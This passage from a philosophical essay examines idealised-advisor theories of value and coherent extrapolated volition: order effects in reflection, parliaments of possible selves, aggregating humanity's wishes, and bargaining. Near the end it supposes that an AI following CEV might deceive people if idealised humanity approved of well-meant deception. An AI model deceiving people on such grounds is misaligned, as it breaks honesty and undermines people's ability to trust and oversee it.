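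Sobel thinks the problem is removing a person's limitations at all. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he writes that these limitations "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". The nun may love her convent partly because she has known nothing else. An adviser who knows every alternative can't love it in that way, and the adviser's cooler view isn't obviously better.

### Why Mara should listen

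Connie Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, discusses the appeal of a "birds-eye point of view" from which a person could see all her possible lives. She argues first that an adviser with this view may have no authority over the person. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this hurts them, but if the woman has none, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would.

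Rosati also argues that there could be no such adviser. A life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity each develop some capacities and stunt others. To appreciate both fully, the adviser would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality, and so no basis for preferring either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is very hard to imagine. He suggests that Rosati might accept a weaker theory, in which "full information" means everything a person is capable of knowing.

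Mara would at least recognise an adviser who had only the knowledge she could acquire herself. But what she can understand at fifty depends partly on what she did at twenty. Years of nursing might let her understand suffering she would otherwise never grasp, while years of studying economics might let her understand something else. Her possible lives would then lead to different advisers, each with all the information she could take in after living that life.

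Rosati also complains that these theories identify a person with her present motives, even though her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are among her motives. That seems right, but if Mara wants to be forgiving and also wants the man who burgled her flat to suffer, the adviser still has to decide which desire to build on.

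Don Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, distinguishes two intuitions behind full-information theories. One is that a person's good must be connected to what motivates her, since otherwise it is unclear why she should care about it. The other is that she can judge her good better when she knows more. Loeb argues that neither Brandt's theory nor Railton's satisfies both.

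A person's informed desires could conflict with what she already cares about. Suppose that if Mara learned everything about insects, she would come to care about them more than about people. If we follow her informed desires, we may recommend a life that means nothing to her now, but if we stick to what she already cares about, we ignore much of how the information would change her.

Shemmer proposes a limit on the adviser's influence. Suppose Mara's informed self converts to a religion, though her information only permits the conversion and doesn't require it, and she now wants Mara to convert too. According to Shemmer, she shouldn't advise this unless she could justify it to Mara, or to someone Mara has good reason to trust. She can tell Mara that the glass contains petrol, because Mara already wants to stay alive, but she can't use her own conversion as a reason for Mara to convert.

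This rule prevents some accidents in the adviser's history from affecting her advice, because she can't pass on new basic desires. But it also rules out advice that most people would welcome. If Mara has eaten only chocolate ice cream, an adviser who prefers vanilla can't recommend it unless it serves a goal Mara already has. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either this kind of theory or our ordinary ideas about what is good for people. The rule also relies on Mara's existing goals, which depend partly on what has happened to her.

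### When the procedure makes the answer

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a broader theory, in which an idealised version of a person determines everything she should value. He had treated this theory as his best guess about the nature of value, but came to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard.

Carlsmith imagines a robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in a part of its code reserved for its goals. We could make this robot far more intelligent and better informed without changing its goal, so if it began to make staples instead, we would know something had gone wrong. He argues that humans have no such place where their values are written down, only a tangle of desires, beliefs, habits and reactions. Idealisation is meant to turn this tangle into a coherent set of values, so we can't check the result against values that were there all along.

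Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, who care only about themselves, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. Should your idealised self read it? You might think now that the novel brainwashes people, but after reading it you would think it had shown you a better way to live. If there were an independent truth about egoism, we could ask which view was right. On this theory, though, your idealised self's opinion settles the matter.

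We might try to exclude influences that would have worked whatever their message, such as a hypnotist who can make people believe anything. Carlsmith replies that many ordinary attachments form this way too, since a child who loves their hometown would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. The rule also fails to exclude the novel, which converts people through its content. We need another way to choose the procedure, and Carlsmith considers three.

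**Full information.** Giving Mara all the information there is won't pick out one idealised Mara if the order in which she learns it affects her values. In Carlsmith's example, someone meets a woman called Suzy, moves to Delaware with her, and through her comes to read the Stoics and spend time with libertarians. In another life he might learn the same things in a different order and end up with different values. Mara also can't work out from the facts alone how much weight to give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. If she can't learn what to value for its own sake from some of the facts, there is no obvious reason why she could learn it from all of them.

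**Mara's actual attitudes could decide the procedure.** But she may be torn about that too. She might want to follow arguments wherever they lead and also to stay loyal to the convictions she shares with her friends. Telling her to use her favourite way of resolving conflicts wouldn't help then, just as a group that disagrees about voting rules can't settle the disagreement by voting under the best rule.

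Her preferences about procedures also don't obviously deserve more authority than her other desires. Suppose she wants a colleague to fail and wishes she didn't want this. Many people would say that her idealised self loses the first desire, but since both are desires, giving the wish priority needs further argument. And if her present choice of procedure can't be wrong, she has no protection against choosing badly. Someone who wanted to stop learning at twenty would have idealised values based on whatever mistakes she had made by then.

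**Let her idealised attitudes decide.** We could say that the right procedure is the one Mara would choose if she were idealised, but we can't tell how to idealise her until we know which procedure is right. Requiring that she approve of the procedure after going through it doesn't help, because more than one procedure can pass. A procedure that includes the novel passes because it makes her an egoist who is glad she read it, and one that leaves it out would also pass if she remained an altruist who was glad she hadn't.

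Carlsmith also considers having copies of a person check each step before she takes it. Ten copies might think about a step for a thousand years. But it is hard to say why there should be ten copies and not a hundred, or who would check the copies. In practice, someone can stop when more checking isn't worth the effort. A definition of Mara's values needs a better reason for stopping at a particular point, because a different stopping point might give her different values.

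### Values with no single answer

Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, calls a person's values under-defined if equally good runs of reflection give different answers, so that no single answer is her own. Values can be under-defined to different degrees. Mara might oppose cruelty in every run but reach a different view about eating animals each time.

Gloor divides a procedure for reflection into the reflection environment, which is what the person has available, and the reflection strategy, which is how she uses it. His favourite environment is a comfortable place, such as a house by a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser that tries to stay neutral. The adviser can answer questions and run experiments on simulated copies of the person. For example, one copy could read Peter Singer before a particular blog, another could read the blog first, and both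 could then report what they had come to value.

That would directly test whether order affects a person's values, but if one copy became an egoist and the other an altruist, Mara would still have to decide which to believe. The order in which she read their reports might affect that decision too.

Setting up the house also involves choices that could affect the outcome. Gloor points out that years alone might make someone lonely, while companions would influence her. With the outside world on pause, she would have no urgent problems to solve, and might never develop the commitment that urgency can produce. She might also find an experience so pleasant that she gave up everything else she cared about to have more of it, and this could feel to her like discovering a new moral truth.

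Someone with a conservative strategy starts with some firm convictions and protects them, while someone with an open-minded strategy tries to learn as much as possible before committing to anything. In the five-view example, a conservative Mara who was certain at nineteen that eating animals was fine would read her book without changing her views. An open-minded Mara might change her mind about all five subjects.

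Gloor argues that neither strategy is always better. An open-minded person must eventually become more conservative to reach an answer. If there were a moral truth to find, she should commit once she could recognise it. Without one, nothing outside her determines when she should commit, and committing a year earlier could give her different values.

He doesn't think under-defined values are always a problem. If Mara concludes in every run of reflection that she should give to the same charity, she needn't care that her conclusions about population ethics differ between runs. She may also accept that some questions have no answer for her. The people with most reason to worry postpone every moral decision because they expect reflection to reveal what they really value, and would form convictions now if they knew that it might not.

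### Relying on what most versions share

Carlsmith grants that these problems would matter less if different procedures led to roughly the same values. That would require the order of the books, the number of copies, the length of reflection and the weight given to intuitions to make little difference to the result. The models of reflection described earlier give little reason to expect this, since even one person could reach end states that contradicted each other.

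Even if every route led to the same values, Mara could still reasonably ask why she should accept them. Suppose the egoist novel is so persuasive that she becomes an egoist whenever she reads it, early or late. Every procedure that gives her full information includes the novel, so they all make her an egoist, and her idealised values are well defined.

A more modest reply is that her values can be partly vague and still guide her, just as some people are bald although no exact number of hairs separates them from everyone else. Carlsmith expects hardly any of his plausible idealised selves to want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, so it would be a mistake for him to do either. A comment on Gwern's essay suggests that when some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and some another, we can call the lives incomparable.

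For many purposes this may be enough. A government can know that Mara would want clean water without knowing her final view of punishment. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* concludes that economists and philosophers can justifiably rely on particular versions of these theories, although significant conceptual and practical problems remain.

How much guidance this gives Mara depends on whether her possible end states differ locally or globally. If they differ only about animals, she can rely on their agreement about everything else. But in the five-view example, the Mara who reads her book early and the Mara who reads it late disagree about everything in the table. They may still agree that torture for fun is wrong, but Mara could know that without an ideal adviser.

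### A parliament of one person's selves

If Mara's possible selves disagree, they could vote. Muehlhauser and Williamson suggested this in 2013, adapting an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They were discussing how an AI might work out one person's values as a step towards combining everyone's. The AI would simulate many versions of Mara, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would then form a parliament, where they would vote and trade with one another.

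This gives Sobel's many advisers a way to reach a joint decision without any of them having to live every life and then forget it. Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledge that problems remain. No member would have the experience to compare all the lives, and members used to a perfect existence might still decide that Mara was better off dead. If most of her possible lives would drive her insane, a randomly selected parliament could have an insane majority.

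The choice of members matters even if they are all sane. Suppose Mara will trust her gut reactions if she meets the surgeon story before her book, and distrust them if she reads the book first. A parliament with one member for each order splits evenly. Now suppose there is also a film of the surgeon story, which has the same effect as the story if she sees it before reading the book. The three can come in six orders, and the book comes first in only two, so the parliament now has a two-to-one majority in favour of gut reactions. It has that majority only because its designer counted the story and the film as separate experiences.

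The designer could instead weight each path by how likely it was in Mara's actual life. If her school library had the book but not the film, more members of the parliament would have read the book first. But the parliament might have been meant to correct for accidents like what a school library stocked.

Muehlhauser and Williamson might reply that the parliament is a way to estimate Mara's values, and that an estimate needn't be perfect. This is fair if she has definite values that the parliament could get roughly right. If her values are under-defined, the parliament has nothing to estimate, and its vote is a compromise between people she might have become. A compromise may be a sensible way to decide, but someone would need to explain why these members and voting rules are fair to Mara.

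### Small steps

The steps from Mara to her idealised self could also be small enough for her to judge each one. She might first want to be less tired, then to learn some statistics, then to spend a year reading history. At each stage she would decide whether to trust the next version of herself. Carlsmith considers this a reasonable way to choose someone to defer to. This approach helps with the egoist novel, because Mara could see where reading it would lead and choose not to read it.

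But a series of small steps can lead her to a view she would have rejected at the start. Suppose we measure her view of family duty from -1 to +1, and each version of her approves only of a successor whose view differs by no more than 0.05. She could go from +0.8 to -0.8 in 32 approved steps. Another series of approved steps could take her to +1, so her final view can depend on the route even when she approves of every step.

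Mara could require that her original self approve every later version. This would limit how far she could drift, but it might also stop her from learning. If she had grown up in a slave-owning family, her original self might have vetoed the version of her who saw that slavery was wrong.

The method also assumes that each version of the person can recognise a bad step. If each step has an independent 1% chance of introducing a mistake that the previous version misses, the chance of at least one such mistake over a hundred steps is about 63%. Later versions might correct such a mistake, but they might also have come to approve of it.

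### Deciding without waiting for an ideal self

Carlsmith responds by no longer treating any idealised self as the final authority. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject this self's values. What he would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he can decide how to respond to it. On this view, people partly create their values by choosing them.

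Gloor similarly thinks that people may need to form some convictions before they finish reflecting, and that forming them now can be reasonable. Mara would have to make judgements just to design her house by the lake. If she can make those, it is unclear why she can't also make judgements about animals or punishment, which are much more familiar to her than experiments on simulated copies of herself. Gloor compares forming moral convictions to choosing between training for marathons and sprints. Both are ways of being fit, and an athlete can commit to one without thinking the other is a mistake.

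This assumes Mara understands her options well enough to choose. Gloor says someone who doesn't should stay open-minded, but an incomplete understanding can feel complete. After reading her book at nineteen, Mara might feel quite certain about animals because she hadn't yet heard the best replies. If she commits then, she may protect a view she reached by accident from the arguments that would have changed it.

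A commitment can give Mara a definite view, but accidents can still influence that view, because what she commits to may depend on what she has recently read. Carlsmith says such choices needn't be as arbitrary as picking one of two identical apples, since the chooser isn't indifferent, but he admits he has no worked-out account of them. It is also unclear what Mara should do at fifty if she no longer agrees with a commitment she made at nineteen. If choosing creates her values, she seems free to choose again, so her earlier choice may have settled less than she thought.

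Sometimes a person can't make the choice herself. Suppose Mara is unconscious after a car crash, and her sister has to decide whether doctors should try an operation that might save her life but would probably leave her dependent on others. Mara never decided whether living longer matters more to her than independence, and different ways of thinking it through would have led her to different answers. Her sister can rule out any option Mara would have rejected however she had thought about it. If both options remain, her sister has to make a choice that Mara never made, and her own values may affect it.

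## Combining the extrapolated values of many people

Mara's sister has to work out what one person would have wanted. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would do this for everyone alive and act on what their wishes had in common. If accidents can change where Mara's reflection ends, they might also change where humanity's does. But the accidents in billions of separate lives could also cancel out, as luck does over billions of coin tosses, and leave humanity's considered wishes much easier to predict than Mara's.

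### What the AI would have to predict

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man called Fred who asks for box A because he guesses that it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Like Mara with her glass of petrol, he is misinformed about what he is asking for. In another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition. To extrapolate it, the AI predicts what Fred would choose if he knew more, thought faster and were more like the person he wishes he were. The last condition matters because Fred also wants to murder Steve. Fred says he wants to stop Steve hurting people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan, so the AI would leave the murder out of his volition.

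The AI should also imagine people who "had grown up farther together". Nobody forms their values alone, so the AI has to predict how people would argue with and influence one another. Yudkowsky hopes the social forces that make people nicer would then affect the result.

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust a prediction of a person's extrapolated wishes. Spread is how unpredictable the wishes are. If Mara's view of eating animals depends on which book she reads first, her wishes about animals have a large spread. Muddle is how far the wishes contradict each other. For example, someone might refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wishes to the person as she is now. Yudkowsky adds that someone who is unsure what kind of person to become may therefore be unsure about hundreds or millions of other decisions.

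These measures limit the AI to acting where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few people strongly disagree. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people could cancel a weak, muddled one among 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

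Within two days Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete, though he published it anyway. He had confused a first procedure for finding out what humanity wants with a pleasant arrangement for people to live under afterwards. He now thought the rules about how much agreement an action needs belonged mainly to the later arrangement. If the first procedure required compromise on everything, people could hardly ever replace it with a better one, because they would have to compromise on that too. So he intended CEV only as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes might immediately replace.

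Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the central idea. The AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control, to the extent that most of them would predictably want the same things. The article describes this as far too difficult for a first advanced AI and recommends building one for limited tasks first. Its conditions leave out growing up together, which affects whether accidental differences in people's experience cancel out.

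### Whether accidents average out

Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might predict the wishes of a whole population much more reliably than those of one person. To see when this is true, imagine that the AI runs the extrapolation many times, with small accidents falling differently in each run. On some moral question, each person ends every run with a leaning between -1 and +1. Let v be the variance of one person's end point from run to run, r the correlation between any two people's end points, and n the number of people. Then:

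variance of the average = v × (r + (1 - r)/n)

The correlation here measures whether the runs that push Mara towards plus also push her neighbours towards plus, not whether they agree with her. She and a neighbour could hold opposite views in every run and still have a correlation of zero, if different accidents affected each of them.

When r is zero, the variance is v/n, which is close to zero for a large population. When r is above zero, adding people shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below rv. The table shows how much the average typically varies between runs, as a percentage of how much one person's end point varies.

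| Correlation (r) | 100 people | 10,000 people | 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 32% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 71% | 71% |

A correlation of 0.01 between two people is too small for either to notice. But if every pair of people is correlated this much, the average of all humanity's extrapolated values is no more predictable than the average for a hundred people whose chance experiences are independent.

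Chance events affect the combined result more when many people share them. If one person misses a bus and never meets a future friend, that affects her and a few others. If the AI doing the extrapolation presents the arguments to everybody in the same order, whichever argument comes first may push billions of people the same way. Joint deliberation can have a similar effect, because a persuasive early speaker influences everyone who listens. Growing up farther together may therefore bring people closer to agreement in any one run of the extrapolation while making what they agree on less predictable.

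Suppose that half of the possible orders of argument lead a person to conclude that eating animals is wrong, and half that it is fine. If the AI gives each person their own random order, about half of humanity ends up on each side in every run. The average view hardly changes between runs, but there is never any agreement to act on. If the AI picks one random order for everyone, people agree unanimously in every run, but in half of the runs they agree that eating animals is wrong and in the other half that it is fine. An AI that tried only one order would find perfect agreement and could miss that chance had decided which view people agreed on. It would have to compare several runs to find this out.

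Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of agreeing, and accidents of reflection are the only source of uncertainty. If the correlation between any two people's answers were 0.01, the 99% range would be roughly 70% to 90%. His range would require a correlation of about 0.0004. His figures are only an illustration, and a rougher forecast might be good enough for many purposes. Even if the forecast were perfect, one person in five would disagree.

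### Extrapolating first or pooling first

The AI also has to decide when to combine people's values. Suppose Ines and Mara each lean 0.1 towards the conventional view of punishment, and Tess leans 0.5 the other way. Suppose also that reflection pushes any leaning to the nearer extreme, as the links between views did in the five-view example.

If each woman reflects first, they end at +1, +1 and -1, and a vote gives +1. If the AI averages their leanings first, it gets -0.1, which reflection pushes to -1, the opposite answer.

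The order of the steps matters in this example because reflection erases how strongly each woman felt to begin with. The vote isn't the cause, since the average of +1, +1 and -1 is also positive. If reflection doubled every leaning instead, the average would be -0.2 whichever step came first. Tess could complain that extrapolating first ignores how much more she cared than the other two. Ines and Mara could answer that after reflection they care as much as she does, and that CEV is supposed to follow people's reflected wishes.

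*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) suggests that different ways of combining values may well favour different people and values. It recommends explicitly modelling how each method affects people's values. Even a model with three people shows that this could be worth doing before anyone chooses a method for the world's population.

Some procedures do pool people before extrapolating. Yudkowsky says that if CEV failed, the programmers could extrapolate from "an idealized generic human" instead. One way to do this would be to average everyone's intuitions and temperament, and then predict how a person with those traits would reflect. But the outcome would depend on a single reflection, so n is 1 in the formula and no accidents cancel. The generic human might also be close to a tipping point when hardly any real person is. If half of humanity leans 0.6 one way and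 half 0.6 the other, the average is zero, and a tiny push could send the generic human to either extreme. Extrapolating people separately would reveal an even split, whereas pooling them first would produce one firm conviction that half of humanity would reject.

Pooling people into one generic human before reflection can hide disagreements that reflection would have left in place, because a single generic human has nobody to disagree with. Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky insists that the procedure mustn't force people's wishes to cohere when they don't. He would let the AI try two orders of evaluation to find a coherent answer, though he doesn't say which two, and would let the programmers make at most about three attempts overall. He wants few attempts because someone who can try many procedures can pick the one whose answer she likes, but with Ines, Mara and Tess, two procedures would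 be enough to give her that choice.

### Whose wishes to include

CEV covers all living humans. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik asks why it shouldn't also include our ancestors on the African savanna, aliens, or whatever intelligent life would have evolved if the dinosaurs had survived. He is especially concerned about animals, which have emotions and something like wishes but can't take part in a moral argument.

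Tomasik suggests trying many starting points and many methods of extrapolation to find out which end states are most common. This could at least rule out unstable moral views. But how common an end state is depends on which minds the AI starts with. If it started with arbitrary possible minds, he thinks, it might find about as many that wanted to increase suffering as wanted to reduce it. If it weighted minds by how often evolution produces them, most would want to reduce suffering, because many kinds of tribes would have norms against causing it. The designer of a parliament of Mara's possible selves had the same problem, since the choice of members could decide the vote.

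Arbital defends the restriction to living humans. If animals or the dead ought to be included, we can add them later on the basis of our extrapolated wishes. If we include them from the start and regret it, the mistake may be permanent. The extrapolated wishes of a parasitic wasp, for example, could be horrifying. Living humans are also the ones who might fight over the AI if it left them out, so including all of them is an obvious arrangement for people to agree on.

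A commenter on the page doubts that equal weighting is so obvious. A rich woman might propose weighting people by their present influence, and a mother of many children might propose counting future generations. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs, so they may be a poor way to avoid conflict.

### How much agreement to expect

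Yudkowsky gives some reasons to hope that people's extrapolated values would agree. Many disagreements come from factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would correct. Hostile wishes also tend to cancel out, since each side in a feud wants the other to suffer, while wishes for everyone to do well add up. This is a reason to expect people to agree that everyone should do well, but they might still disagree about what doing well is.

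People could disagree about that even if they all accepted the same kind of moral theory. *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) describes many "free variables" that consequentialists set differently. According to a summary, LessWrong's *Moral divergence*, hedonists disagree about how much each pleasant or painful state is worth. Those who want to satisfy preferences disagree about what a preference is, and about whether it matters that preferences are satisfied or only that people feel satisfied. All of them have to decide how to compare different people's utilities, and whether to add them up or average them.

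In practice these people mostly recommend similar actions. Shulman and colleagues attribute this to similar intuitions, because they think people usually reach moral decisions through intuition and find the theory to justify them afterwards. An AI that followed only the explicit theory would lack these intuitions and might behave very differently, so they think the differences between theories still matter. Shulman and colleagues conclude that machine ethics needs to draw on moral psychology, but they don't offer a rule for combining the theories that remain. Their argument is about AIs, but it is also a reason to worry about extrapolated humans. If long reflection led people to trust their theories more and their shared intuitions less, small differences between the theories would start to affect what they recommend.

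Forethought similarly argues that people who agree on what to do today could disagree once they have far more power. Today, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied preferences both want to cure diseases. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to create minds in uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would consider nearly worthless. The two could make many improvements they both want before reaching a point where each one's best future ruled out the other's. If no moral truths exist apart from people's attitudes, Forethought sees little reason to expect different people to reach the same answers to so many detailed questions through reflection.

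### Acting only where people agree

CEV doesn't require people to agree about everything. Ruby, pedrochaves and colleagues, in a wiki article also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, quote Yudkowsky's explanation that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's wishes that cohere, and isn't a prediction that their wishes will cohere. Where reflection could lead to several different conclusions, the AI should keep acceptable options open rather than choose between them. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

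Leaving a matter open when people's extrapolated wishes conflict works well for pizza toppings, because one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else's. It works less well for animals. If the conflict is over whether farming pigs is wrong and the AI leaves the matter open, farmers will presumably carry on as before, and the pigs will be no better off than if the AI had sided with the farmers. Some options also disappear while everyone waits, as when a species dies out.

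A designer could avoid the need for agreement by giving each person a separate AI that followed only her own extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky accepts this as a possible final arrangement but not as a starting point. A group could later decide to separate, but separate individuals could not change the rules for how they interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. He also worries that an AI that followed only a six-month-old's own wishes might turn the baby into something very strange, because the idea that it should grow into an ordinary adult is its parents' and not its own.

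He is surprisingly relaxed about the possibility that something as small as a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could change humanity's future. He accepts that different reasonable definitions of extrapolation might lead to different stable end points, each best by its own standard, and says this is fine so long as each is a nice place to live. He began thinking about such proposals when he read Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. So evidence that values depend on accidents isn't by itself an objection to CEV as he understands it. The harder question is who decides that all the end points are nice. Everyone can accept any of them if they differ only about pizza, but if they differ as much as the two versions of Mara who read her book at different times, people who reach one end point may be horrified by another.

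People's extrapolated values might hardly agree at all. Yudkowsky says humanity may not want anything in the relevant sense, in which case the procedure should fail rather than invent a result. Arbital says that if the AI reported that people didn't even share a wish not to become paperclips, the designers would probably have defined extrapolation badly and should think again. But they shouldn't do this a dozen times, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose flaws nobody could see. For small conflicts, such as when two people want different juices and you can bring only one, Arbital says to look for a juice they both like and, if there isn't one, to "flip a coin or something".

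Widespread agreement can also be a problem. Arbital imagines that 90% of people, after any reasonable extrapolation, would approve of keeping artificial people as slaves. It suggests a yes-or-no vote on the result, based on the extrapolated wishes of the people who helped to build the AI. If the vote was no, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's motives that would ignore everyone else's wishes if it had unchecked power. After a second no, the AI would shut down. This might prevent a disaster, but the formula suggests that the contributors' vote would be less predictable than humanity's, because there are far fewer of them and they have probably read many of the same books and talked to one another for years.

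### Bargaining over the rest

Forethought thinks that agreement among everyone is unlikely and puts more hope in bargaining between groups that still disagree. Suppose most people want a comfortable future of a familiar kind, and a small group wants to create as much happiness as possible. If the majority took our galaxy and the minority took all the others that humanity could reach, each would get almost everything it wanted. Such a bargain can work without agreement about values, but only if the groups' values can be satisfied in different places or with different things.

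People with similar values may find it harder to strike such a bargain. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both think worship is very important but worship different gods, and Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with Bob, because she and Bob want to use the same things for incompatible purposes. Ines and Mara might likewise have little to offer each other if both came to think that nothing mattered more than how people treat animals, but happening to read things in a different order had left them with opposite ideas of good treatment.

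A bargain also depends on who has power when people make it, and on what would happen without a deal. According to Forethought, timing matters too, because people who are still fairly poor may be satisfied with a comfortable life and leave the rest to others. Once they are rich, anything more they want may be something they can never have enough of, such as galaxies. An accident that decided when the bargaining took place would affect everyone's share at once, so its effects wouldn't average out.

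Tomasik expects a compromise weighted by power to be the best that most people can hope for, but he doesn't want to call it morally right, because it treats the weak unfairly. Animals would get only what their human sympathisers won for them. Arbital is more hopeful about animals, because few people would care much about being able to hurt them in a world of plenty. In a parliament of everyone's extrapolated wishes, a minority that cared a great deal about animals could use most of its influence to protect them.

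But spiteful people could exploit the same system. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with an objection to one version, in which a randomly chosen member becomes dictator if the talks fail. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the other 99% would all create heaven, failed talks are worth this much to them on average:

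0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (-100) = -0.01

This is slightly worse than having no future, which counts as zero. They would therefore do better to give the 1% everything they asked for, short of hell. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to start from a random dictator. Forethought worries about threats more generally. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he pays her. Carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of what bargaining had gained.

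### Doing without a shared end point

Some recent papers reject the search for humanity's extrapolated wishes altogether. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls CEV perhaps the most perfect expression of the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for AI to discover, a framing it doesn't find very useful. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) proposes asking "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values. It objects to CEV even as an unreachable ideal, because people would still give the ideal priority.

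The simulations of reflective equilibrium support part of this criticism, but someone can doubt that humanity has a hidden goal and still want to know what nearly everyone would reject after thinking about it. Living together also doesn't settle how people should treat those who have no part in the arrangement. For example, meat-eaters and vegetarians already live together fairly peacefully, but pigs are still farmed for meat.

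*Positive Alignment* (2026) favours AI that helps people to flourish, and doesn't assume that everyone's flourishing leads to one coherent end point. It describes many people and organisations pursuing different goals, and expects the target to change over time, so lasting disagreement is no obstacle to it. However, the paper acknowledges that CEV addressed a different question, namely what a single superintelligence should do if it were shaping the whole future. Anyone designing such an AI would still need an answer.

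A fourth paper, *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), proposes a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules for AI systems, with room above it for people to hold different values. The argument is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with these in place. CEV already relies on accuracy and competence, since it imagines people who know more and think faster. Developers can check both now without extrapolating anyone's values. The proposals differ if idealised humanity approves of something the floor rules out, such as some well-meant deception. An AI following CEV would then deceive people, while one with the floor would not.

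So the floor would remain even if people agreed about nothing else, but someone has to choose it today, before the reflection that might show it to be wrong. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into CEV for this reason, and guessed that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A floor of moral rules written in 1800 might well have banned such marriages forever. A floor that demanded only accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules would have aged better, but it would not have required an end to slavery.
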